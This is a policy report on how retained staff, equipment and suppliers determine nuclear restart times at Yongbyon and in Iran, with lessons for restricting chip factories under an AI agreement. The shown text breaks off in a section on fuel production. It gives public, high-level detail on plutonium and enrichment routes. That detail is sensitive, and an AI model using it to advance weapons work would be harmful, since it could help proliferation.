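# Skilled staff and unwritten know-how in nuclear restarts, and the lesson for chip factories under an AI agreement

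## What restarting a nuclear programme requires

A nuclear restart means reopening or expanding facilities that a state had shut down or scaled back, often under an agreement with other governments. Two such agreements have collapsed since 2000. North Korea reopened its Yongbyon nuclear complex after the 1994 Agreed Framework broke down, and Iran expanded uranium enrichment after the United States left the 2015 deal known as the JCPOA. One explanation for how quickly such work can resume is that both states kept the operators, engineers and centrifuge makers who had run their programmes. On this view, the valuable asset is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and that documents alone cannot pass on. Explicit knowledge, such as drawings, recipes and operating records, can be archived for later use.

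What determines the speed of a nuclear restart also matters for an international agreement to limit AI, if governments ever reach one. Such an agreement might close or restrict the factories that make advanced chips, and experienced engineers run those factories too. If the speed of a restart depends on staff, closing a factory but leaving its engineers together would delay a restart only briefly. If it depends on machines or materials, the engineers matter less and the agreement should focus on hardware.

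### Two routes to fissile material

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes in a nuclear weapon. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where the chain reaction in uranium fuel releases neutrons. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures some of them and turns by stages into plutonium-239 (Carnegie Endowment, *A Plutonium Primer*, 2004). Workers then move the spent fuel rods to a reprocessing plant, dissolve them in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. The first stages of reprocessing take place in "hot cells", rooms with thick concrete walls, where technicians run and repair much of the equipment by remote control (Albright and Brannan, *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities*, 2007).

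Yongbyon has one facility for each stage: a fuel fabrication plant, a reactor rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, and a reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, has visited the site several times. He writes in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (2010) that the reactor burns natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel, and that it could yield about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

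The uranium route needs no reactor. Chemists turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which operators feed into centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators join many into a cascade. Shortly before the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025, Iran was running over a hundred cascades of about 160 to 180 machines each, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. How quickly a state can reach weapons grade depends on its centrifuge capacity and its starting material. Gas already at 60% needs relatively little further work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

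Weaponization, turning fissile material into a working weapon, is a separate job. In an implosion design, a shell of high explosive squeezes a fissile core until the core can sustain a chain reaction. The builders need a reliable detonation system, and they have to cast and machine the metal core. They can do much of this work before any fissile material exists. According to Hecker, North Korea built a bomb quickly once it had plutonium because it had already tested the non-nuclear components. "Breakout", a term common in writing on Iran, covers only the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, so a short breakout time does not mean that a finished bomb is equally close.

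### Freeze, disablement and dismantlement

In the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the freeze. In exchange, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors and, until the first was complete, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, according to NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme.

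Under the JCPOA, Iran kept enriching uranium but on a smaller scale, in return for sanctions relief. The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67% uranium-235 and restricted its centrifuges, so that breakout would take at least a year. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits.

Negotiators distinguish three levels of shutdown. In a freeze, operators shut down the facilities but leave them intact, and inspectors monitor them. Hecker described Yongbyon's 2007 monitored stand-by as "readily reversible" in slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

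Disablement goes further by removing or cutting parts, so that a restart takes longer but remains possible. The idea grew out of North Korea's quick restart in 2003, which persuaded US officials that a new agreement should not allow another quick restart. *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (Hecker, 2008) lists twelve disablement actions at Yongbyon, ten of them complete by mid-February 2008. For example, workers had taken out seven uranium conversion furnaces and cut two of the four steam lines into the reprocessing plant. They stored all the equipment they removed. North Korean officials had pressed for non-destructive steps like these, and the chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, wanted a combination that would delay a restart by about a year.

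Dismantlement means taking facilities apart, so that a restart requires building them again. Albright and Brannan draw the line between disablement and dismantlement at the point where repairing a facility would take about as long as building a new one. Some of the options they describe come close to that point. For example, workers could disperse gadolinium oxide, a powder that absorbs neutrons, among the reactor's graphite blocks. The reactor could not run until someone removed the powder, which would probably mean replacing the graphite inside a highly radioactive structure. Even the country's best operators would be of limited use for that work. The more thoroughly a plant is shut down, the less a restart depends on people who know how to run it and the more it depends on people who can manufacture and install its parts.

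### What has to be in place

To restart a nuclear programme, a state needs, besides skilled staff, working equipment, feed material, any goods it cannot make itself, and a decision by its leaders to go ahead. Yongbyon shows how each of these can fail independently of the others.

Equipment decays without maintenance, which the rules of the 2007 disablement barred. Site officials told Hecker that North Korea would lose the ability to restart if the ban lasted long, though they did not define "long". North Korea was also short of fuel. In early 2008 it had less than a quarter of a reactor load of finished fuel rods. It also held about 12,000 bare rods for a larger, unfinished reactor, but using them might require machining and would certainly require new magnesium alloy cladding. North Korea would first have to rebuild parts of the fuel plant, and Hecker expected the whole job to take close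 to a year.

A facility with capable staff and working machinery can still sit idle if it depends on outside suppliers. The managers of Yongbyon's Soviet-built research reactor said it could have run for several more decades with minor enhancements. But they had received no new fuel since the Soviet Union dissolved.

The political decision to restart differs from the other requirements because it starts the clock. In this report, restart time runs from that decision until a facility regains its earlier output. Years of hesitation beforehand do not count, though they may matter more to the outside world than the months of work that follow. Iran is the current example. Two weeks after the US strikes of June 2025, CSIS judged that the country's technical knowledge would survive them and that the open question was whether its leaders wanted to spend billions of dollars on rebuilding. US and Iranian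 officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Inspectors cannot fully check this because Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites and out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Restart time as the longest chain of tasks

Some tasks in a restart have to wait for others. Nobody can load fuel before someone has made it. Other tasks can proceed side by side, such as making fuel and repairing the reprocessing plant. Project planners draw this as a network in which each path from start to finish is a chain of dependent tasks. The project cannot end before its slowest chain does, so the shortest possible completion time equals the length of the longest path, a standard result that Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *On the Complexity of Delaying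 an Adversary's Project*, apply to weapons programmes. In symbols:

*T* = max over all chains *c* of ( *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ )

Here *T* is the restart time and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the durations of the tasks in chain *c*. The restart time is the total duration of the tasks in the chain that takes longest.

Suppose that making new reactor fuel takes twelve months and repairing the reprocessing plant takes four. If both are done at the same time, the restart takes twelve months. Doubling the repair crew might cut the repairs to two months, but the restart would still take twelve. Extra machinists in the fuel plant would help only if the plant is short of machinists rather than furnaces. Tasks usually also have a minimum duration, which Brown and colleagues define as one that no additional resources can reduce. For example, a reactor that makes 6 kilograms of plutonium a year needs about a year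 of operation to produce a bomb's worth, however good its crew.

The same arithmetic applies to US estimates of how long Iran would need to build a first weapon. When negotiators concluded the JCPOA, US intelligence agencies assessed that weaponization would take Iran one year and that producing the fissile material under the deal's limits would take at least as long. Because the agencies assumed that Iran could do both in parallel, they estimated about one year in total. The Congressional Research Service reports that by spring 2022 the State Department's estimate for producing the material had dropped to as little as one week, while its estimate for weaponization remained about a year. On the same assumption, a roughly fifty-fold gain in enrichment speed had left the total almost unchanged. Later estimates for weaponization are shorter. The Arms Control Association considers that before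 June 2025 Iran could probably have built warheads within six months. Even at six months, weaponization would have taken longer than producing the material.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that there are enough skilled staff to run parallel chains at the same time. If the same few specialists must both fix the furnaces and recommission the reprocessing line, they have to do one job after the other, and the restart takes longer than calculated. Having only a few specialists can therefore delay a restart even when none of their tasks is especially long.

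### The claim in four premises

The claim that retained staff explain fast restarts combines several statements, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. A restart needs skills that records do not convey. Yongbyon's written record is certainly large. In 2008 North Korea handed over copies of more than 18,800 pages of operating records for the reactor and the reprocessing plant, according to slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). The telling case would be a crew that had those pages, had never worked at the site and had nobody to ask. If it restarted a comparable plant about as fast as the original operators, the premise would be wrong.

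2. North Korea and Iran kept the people who had these skills. Staff lists, interviews or site visits could refute this by showing that key operators had retired, emigrated or moved to unrelated work before the restart. Evidence that people had stayed on the payroll but lost their skill during idle years would count against it too. That kind of evidence is harder to come by, since a visitor can meet an engineer without learning whether he can still do the job.

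3. Those people, more than stored equipment or material, set the pace. The premise would be in trouble if the same organisation brought one facility back quickly and another slowly, in line with the condition of the machinery. Hecker's forecasts from 2008 already lean against it. He expected a full restart of Yongbyon to take six to twelve months while most of the fuel was still in the reactor, and twelve to eighteen months if workers finished unloading it and North Korea gave up its spare rods. Nothing about the workforce differed between the two cases. But he was estimating for a site with its staff in place, and his figures give no idea of how long newcomers would have needed.

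4. Removing those people would have slowed the restart. Evidence against this would be a programme that lost important staff and kept to its schedule, because deputies stepped in or because the missing people's work had time to spare. CSIS expects Iran to be able to replace its dead scientists "over time", which leaves open how much time, and whether the delay would fall on the longest chain.

Premise 4 can hold even if premise 3 fails. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with six tasks. Five of them form the longest chain, and an outside power can delay any one of these, and so the whole project, by two weeks. The sixth task runs alongside with two weeks to spare, but an attack on it delays it by six weeks, so the project finishes four weeks late. The sixth task is therefore the better target, even though it was not holding anything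 up. The same could be true of skilled staff. At Yongbyon, the fuel supply may have set the schedule while experienced operators were available, but losing those operators might still have made another chain the longest. A restart with the staff in place can therefore be evidence against premise 3 without settling premise 4.

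## Why some know-how stays in people and how fast it fades

The premise that a restart needs skills that records do not convey goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. *The Less Apparent Component* (Dennis, 2013) traces the idea to Polanyi's fear that governments would take over the planning of science. He argued that only practising researchers had the knowledge needed to manage it.

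Historians have found the same pattern in laboratories. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but builders elsewhere often failed unless one of Lawrence's students joined them. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

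The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article that also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Many defence scholars hold that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi agree only about explicit knowledge, which survives as long as copies of it do. Tacit knowledge survives only if people practise it and train successors. Suppose bomb design depends on tacit knowledge and all design work stops for about two generations. The last experienced designers would die without successors, and later designers could not build a weapon simply by copying the drawings, reports and perhaps old warheads that remained. They would have to repeat much of the original development.

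MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that this would be slow and perhaps visible to intelligence agencies, not that it would be impossible. Ritchie (2023) has since widened the argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that lasting disarmament means "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that.

Nuclear restarts usually follow halts of years rather than generations, so the argument applies to them in a weaker form. The question is how much of the original development replacements would have to repeat if a state lost its experienced staff.

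### Evidence from the bomb programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. This history shows that the builders had a lot to learn, but not that they couldn't write it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of the knowledge the builders lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

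Their interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the US weapons laboratories give more direct evidence. Designers relied on computer simulations that left out parts of the physics, so they needed experience to judge which results to trust. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers. Production also took skill. For one warhead, workers had to strip the oxide from metal parts before bonding them, and they judged by eye when a surface was clean because no instrument did it as well.

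Dennis also gives the ten-year figure, as does Buffett (2013) in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, but both draw on MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, so they add no independent support. The designers also had an interest in the answer, since many opposed a nuclear test ban and the case for testing is stronger if designers cannot learn their trade without it. However, the laboratories' computer specialists did not defend the simulations, as they might have been expected to do.

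A bigger limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact modern warheads, in which a small error can ruin the explosion. Larger, simpler designs tolerate more error, so a state that repeats its own first design would need less of this judgement.

The third body of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an atomic bomb. In 1945 the Soviet team received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and had to repeat the calculations and experiments. Britain started with more knowledge, because over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory, but its bomb still took five years. The British team could not stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so it filled the gaps with PVC tape.

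These durations do not measure the value of tacit knowledge. Both countries had to produce their own plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union, even though it had experienced people and the Soviet Union had only documents. Britain had fewer resources, and other parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The first tests succeeded in both countries, and in France and China. A lack of inherited skill seems to have made these programmes slower and more laborious without stopping them.

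The early failures at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, are weak evidence about what newcomers could achieve by following records closely. Its cleared staff could consult the Los Alamos records, yet its first two tests, in spring 1953, both fizzled, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Dennis takes this to show how hard it is for even well-trained people with full access to classified information to make a weapon. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two devices had cores of uranium hydride instead of metal, so the records described a different kind of bomb.

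Pakistan is a better example. According to US officials, China gave it a tested bomb design, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the implosion system.

MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reasons not to overstate their case. Anyone starting now knows that a bomb is possible, which the Los Alamos team did not. Engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power or in work on conventional explosives. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the weapons that states have chosen to build. On this last point, Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts an American experiment in the 1960s, in which Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody asked them to build the bomb, which is the stage that requires most of the skills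 in dispute.

### Skills that people rebuild, write down or put into machines

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that tacit knowledge arises from working relations, such as those between designers and production engineers, and that people can rebuild it by working together again. He objects to treating it as a stock that drains away as people retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly agree, since they describe designers' judgement as something a community holds and passes on. If Sims is right, a programme that loses some individuals but keeps its working groups should recover faster than its headcount suggests, while one that scatters its groups should recover more slowly, even if every member stays in the country.

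Equipment can also replace a skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train staff to use it.

Buying equipment was not enough for Iraq's nuclear bomb project. Before 1991 Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs, but it still had no finished design when the Gulf War ended the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi put much of this down to a shortage of skilled people. A state restarting its own plant is better placed, because its stored machines already include solutions that its engineers once had to work out.

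Centrifuges are the hardest case for the premise. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concludes that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help. According to a passage from the paper, reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fits in a school cafeteria and enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

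Iran's early centrifuge failures show what a new team has to find out for itself. Many of the machines became unbalanced and flew apart, and the engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands. Traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, uses the case to show the importance of tacit knowledge and estimates that Iran lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

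But "wear gloves" is easy to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition covers both knowledge that can't be put into words and knowledge that could be but hasn't been. Departing workers can record the second kind if someone thinks to ask them.

Unwritten know-how can also be written down later. Gernot Zippe developed centrifuges in the Soviet Union, and after his release in 1956, US officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. That led to new machines in the United States and in the European countries that formed the enrichment company Urenco, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The first transfer required Zippe himself, but decades later Iraqi engineers got useful specifications from a report he had written in 1960.

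Kemp's finding weakens the premise for basic centrifuges but does not refute it. He shows that a state can build them without inherited skill, but not that it can do so quickly. He accepts that export controls slow states down by forcing them to find and fix problems themselves. Experienced staff save that time in a restart because they have already worked through those problems.

### Four kinds of know-how

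Kemp also found that one obstacle remains. He told MIT News, in a *3 Questions* interview, that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. MacKenzie and Spinardi's explanation for Iraq instead stresses a shortage of skilled staff. Both explanations may be correct, since "know-how" covers several things. Argote (1996), in *Organizational learning curves*, asks whether the gains from experience reside in individual workers, in an organisation's structure or in its technology. For restarts, it helps to separate four kinds of know-how, because a programme can lose one and keep the others.

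| Kind | Example | What destroys it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Seeing when a metal surface is free of oxide | Retirement, death, emigration, lack of practice | Work beside an expert, or trial and error |
| Team routine | Senior designers checking younger colleagues' simulations | Breaking up the group | Working together again |
| Supplier skill | A vendor's way of making a material | Closure of the vendor, or a change in its process | Finding and testing a new source |
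| Management experience | Coordinating laboratories, plants and budgets | Departure of the leaders | Managers from other large projects |

Workers can lose skill even if they stay in an organization. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effects of turnover from those of skill decay, and found that skill decay was sizeable. A restart team with all its old members may therefore perform worse than it once did.

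Lost supplier skill is easy to miss because the programme's own staff are all still there. People from the US weapons complex told MacKenzie and Spinardi that vendors close or drop products, and that "equivalent" replacement materials never match exactly. Plant staff may discover the difference only when the product fails.

Management experience seems to transfer more easily from other fields. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had previously built the Pentagon. The Soviet designers struggled with production until an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, joined them in 1948. A state that has lost its nuclear managers may be able to find others in its arms industry, but it would have more trouble finding someone who has handled molten plutonium.

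### How fast production experience fades

No one has measured forgetting in a closed nuclear plant. The available figures come from factories that kept detailed production records. Economists start from the learning curve, the observation that the labour needed per unit falls as a factory gains experience:

*h* = *a* × *K*⁻ᵇ

Here *h* is the hours of labour per unit, *K* is accumulated experience, *a* is a constant and *b* sets how steeply hours fall. The simplest version counts every unit ever made as experience. To allow for forgetting, economists let old experience shrink each month:

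*K*(this month) = *λ* × *K*(last month) + *q*

The retention rate *λ* is the share of experience that carries over from one month to the next, and *q* is last month's output. If *λ* is 1, no experience is lost. If recent output predicts current labour hours better than older output does, the estimate of *λ* is below 1. This method estimates forgetting from productivity and does not test what workers remember.

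In a 1990 paper, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the US shipyards that built Liberty ships, which were standard cargo vessels, during the Second World War. They estimated that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month. They found no significant effect from hiring and firing, so the result does not show that departing workers took the experience with them.

The economist Lanier Benkard studied the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, using labour data for each aircraft. The production rate rose and fell sharply, which makes forgetting easier to detect because old experience has time to fade during a slump. He estimated that about 39% of experience was lost each year, far less than in the shipyards.

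Later work questioned both sets of results. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found in the historical records of Calship, one of the largest yards, that some of what looked like learning had other causes. Much of the rise in output per worker coincided with more equipment and with lower quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures.

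Thompson (2007) then used new data from the National Archives in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month and leaves out the possibility of zero.

For aircraft, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue that high estimates of forgetting can arise when the data omit other influences on productivity. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes evidence from strikes at the plants that built the MD-80 and the L-1011. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike but soon returned to normal. During the strikes, supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the line. This suggests that an organisation can cope with a short absence of workers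 if its managers know the production work, but it is weak evidence about an absence of several years.

### An eight-year halt

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted about eight years. If a factory makes nothing for that long, *q* is zero and experience shrinks by the same proportion every year. At Benkard's rate, 61% of experience survives each year, so about 2% (0.61⁸) is left after eight years. The other published rates give very different answers.

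| Estimate | Left after one year | Left after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, 25% lost a month | 3% | almost none |
| Argote and colleagues, 15% lost a month | 14% | almost none |
| Benkard, 39% lost a year | 61% | 2% |
| Thompson, 6% lost a month | 48% | 0.3% |
| Thompson, 3% lost a month | 69% | 5% |
| Thompson, no loss | 100% | 100% |

A factory that lost 98% of its experience during a halt would need about three and a half times as many labour hours per unit when it restarted, not fifty times as many. This assumes that each doubling of experience cuts labour per unit by 20%, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing. Each halving then raises labour by 25%, and a fall to 2% is between five and six halvings.

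Even that is probably too pessimistic for a nuclear plant in a freeze. The formula counts only output as practice, so it treats a crew that maintains its equipment, as Yongbyon's did, like one that has stopped working. If each year of maintenance added experience equal to 10% of the original stock, 27% of the experience would remain after eight years instead of 2%. The first units would then take about 1.5 times the old hours, so a modest amount of related work would remove most of the penalty. The 10% is only an illustration, since no one has measured the real figure.

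How much the work helps depends on which skills it exercises. Servicing pumps and cranes in a reprocessing plant gives technicians practice in repairs but not in dissolving spent fuel. Skills can also slip without anyone noticing. The United States paused nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, while its weapon designers kept running simulations. Some senior staff left, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that younger colleagues came to trust the simulations more. A later test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much weapons deteriorate as tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, decays. The designers had worked throughout the pause, but they could not find the error without tests.

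### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost manufacturing knowledge in the US weapons programme is Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989. About a decade later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Difficulties in making the material again delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost.

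The effort to remake Fogbank had thin records and no original production facility, although it is often described as a case where the records survived and only the people were missing. An account published by Los Alamos also attributes the difficulty to a missing impurity. The new team followed the historical process as well as it could, but its product did not meet the standard. Investigators found that one of the original ingredients had contained a substance that left an essential impurity in the finished material, which the original workers had not known mattered. Modern suppliers cleaned their materials more thoroughly and removed that substance.

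Retaining those workers would have helped, since they had seen similar faults before and might have recognised them sooner. But they could not have named the cause, because they did not know it and it was not in their records. The missing knowledge was about a supplier's practices, which had changed while the line was closed. The new team solved the problem by analysis, resumed production in 2008 and could then control quality better than its predecessors had.

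The United States has since faced a similar task with plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads. Time reports that the skilled workforce dwindled during a three-decade break in manufacturing, and that the government has spent around $5 billion overhauling the facilities at Los Alamos. Because the staff and the buildings declined together, it is unclear from that figure how much of the difficulty comes from lost skill.

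## North Korea: the same staff with different results

Yongbyon is a better test of how much staff matter than the American pit programme, where staff and buildings declined together. One organisation ran the whole complex, but its facilities were in very different condition after the freeze of 1994 to 2002. The small reactor was running again within three months, two larger ones never ran, and engineers spent more than four years replacing the corroded equipment for one step in fuel production. If retained staff had set the pace of the restart, the facilities should have recovered at similar speeds.

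Most of the evidence comes from Hecker, who visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) combines what he saw and heard there with satellite images. The main informant was Ri Hong Sop, Yongbyon's director for most of that time. Ri answered technical questions freely, but he had reasons to make his site look capable, and Hecker could check only part of what he said.

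### The small reactor in 2003

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. Braun and colleagues say the reactor restarted in January 2003, but officials at the site said February, according to Hecker's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* (2004). The US government confirmed the restart on 27 February. A day earlier, Secretary of State Colin Powell had praised North Korea for leaving the reactor idle, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Restarts Reactor At Nuclear Plant* (2003).

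The speed surprised many analysts, because the reactor had stood idle for eight years. Ri said it was possible because his staff had maintained the reactor throughout the freeze. They also had a full load of 8,000 fuel rods, made before the freeze and ready to insert. In 1994 operators had needed 36 days to unload the core. If loading took about as long, it would have filled much of the time between the inspectors' departure and the first reports of a plume over the reactor, leaving little time for major repairs. The reactor must therefore have been close to working order already.

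Experience helped as well. In the 1980s the reactor's neutrons had been unevenly distributed, which overheated the lower part of the core, and fuel rods often failed. Operators evened out the distribution by leaving control rods partly inserted, and later by replacing some fuel rods with steel dummies. The chief engineer told Hecker's group that his team had taken these problems into account in 2003. In the first year after the restart, only one rod's cladding ruptured. A crew that knew nothing of the earlier trouble might have repeated it. But this remedy is easy to write down, since a plan of the core with the dummies marked would cover most of it. The low failure rate shows that the lesson survived the freeze, but it may have survived in written records as well as in memory.

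The fuel provides a check on how well the reactor ran. Its burnup is the heat that each tonne has released, measured in megawatt-days. The core holds 50 tonnes of uranium, and full power is 25 megawatts of heat, so:

days at full power = burnup × 50 ÷ 25

Ri gave a burnup of 330 for the fuel loaded in 2003, which equals 660 days at full power. That fuel spent about 760 days in the reactor, so average output was about 85% of the maximum. The core unloaded in 1994 had reached a burnup of about 650, or 1,300 days at full power. Hecker put its time in the reactor at four to six years, so its average output was between 59% and 89% of the maximum. By this measure the reactor regained its earlier output almost at once.

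The next core also stayed in the reactor for about 760 days, from June 2005 to July 2007, but Braun and colleagues estimate a lower burnup, of less than 200. That implies the reactor averaged little more than half power at best, which is hard to reconcile with Ri's statement to Hecker in late 2006 that it was running at full power without big fluctuations. Ri also said that operators had lowered the outlet temperature from 350°C to 300°C, mainly to protect the cladding, and had removed damaged rods a couple of times. Nothing suggests that the crew had become less skilled, so if output did fall, caution over ageing fuel is a likelier reason.

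### Reprocessing the stored fuel

The reprocessing plant restarted at least as quickly. Its managers said they began work on the 8,000 spent rods from the 1994 core in mid-January 2003 and finished at the end of June. They put the plant's capacity at 375 kilograms of uranium a day, with four six-hour shifts. At that rate, the 50 tonnes of uranium in the rods would have taken 133 days. The work took about 165 days, so the plant averaged about 80% of its stated rate, counting any time lost to start-up problems.

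No outsider watched this happen. A year later, Hecker saw that the rods were gone from their storage pool and that the plant was in good repair. His hosts also handed him a jar containing a slightly warm piece of metal that looked like plutonium. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that North Korea had the equipment and technical know-how to reprocess on this scale, but that he could not prove the metal came from these rods.

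Long practice cannot explain the plant's speed if North Korea's earlier declarations were true. Before the freeze, it had declared only one test with spent fuel, in 1990, which used about 80 rods and yielded about 60 grams of plutonium. The 2003 campaign handled a hundred times as many rods. The analyst David Albright has estimated that North Korea separated up to 8.5 kilograms before 1992. If so, the crew had more practice than North Korea admitted. Published knowledge also helped. The plant used PUREX, the standard process for separating plutonium, and its design appears to follow published data on a European plant at Mol, Belgium. This weakens the premise that a restart needs unwritten skills, at least for reprocessing.

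Some of the staff had also handled the same fuel recently. The rods had begun to corrode in their pool, so a US team helped the North Koreans repack all 8,000 of them, underwater, into 400 steel canisters. The work lasted until June 2000, less than three years before the staff emptied the pool in 2003. The freeze had therefore given fuel handlers several years of relevant practice.

The staff did more than resume the old routine. They told Hecker that they had needed three months to install and prepare a line that turned plutonium oxide into metal. By 2005 they had also replaced the box-shaped tanks that separate plutonium and uranium from the waste with vertical columns, which raised the plant's capacity by about 30%. Braun and colleagues give this in one place as a 30% rise to about 480 kilograms a day and in another as a 30% rise above 480. The first version fits the 2004 figure of 375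 kilograms, since a 30% rise from there would give about 490. The engineers made the change because the columns left less plutonium in the waste; North Korea did not need the extra capacity. Few restarts would require this much of their staff, and the work is the best evidence that Yongbyon still had capable process engineers after the freeze.

### The reactors nobody maintained

The freeze did far more damage to two larger reactors that were under construction in 1994. One, at Yongbyon, was designed to produce 50 megawatts of electricity and, according to Ri, was within a year of completion. The other, a 200-megawatt reactor about 20 kilometres away at Taechon, had been under construction for two years. Together they could have produced roughly 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with 6 kilograms from the small reactor.

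Nobody did preservation work on the 50-megawatt reactor during the freeze. In January 2004 Hecker saw cracked concrete, heavily corroded steel and a building without windows. Ri told him in 2005 that a design study had nevertheless found that construction could continue with the original structure and much of the original equipment. Ri added that the core had already been made and that his workers were ready. Hecker's group understood him to mean that the job would take a couple of years.

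By November 2006 workers had done almost nothing except preparatory work such as removing rust. Ri said the main problem was that factories outside Yongbyon had to recover before they could do their part. Since importing anything was difficult, North Korea would have to make everything itself. When Hecker returned in 2010, workers were tearing the reactor down. Ri had thought as early as 2005 that starting the Taechon reactor over would probably cost less than continuing with it.

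These failures do not show how much the lack of equipment mattered, because the leadership may never have decided to finish the reactors. Ri said in 2006 that he had sent his superiors a schedule and was waiting for instructions. Building a reactor also takes different skills from running one. But the case does show that a workforce can be ready and still unable to proceed. The missing capacity was in the supply industry. It is harder to preserve there, because a site director cannot control who stays at another ministry's factory or what that factory makes. Braun and colleagues judged in 2016 that North Korea still clearly had the know-how to build a new 50-megawatt reactor, but it had made no attempt to do so.

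### One corroded step in fuel production

To make fuel for the small reactor, Yongbyon's chemists turn uranium ore concentrate into uranium dioxide, then use hydrofluoric acid to turn the dioxide into uranium tetrafluoride. Metalworkers reduce the tetrafluoride to metal, cast and machine it into rods, and enclose them in a magnesium alloy.

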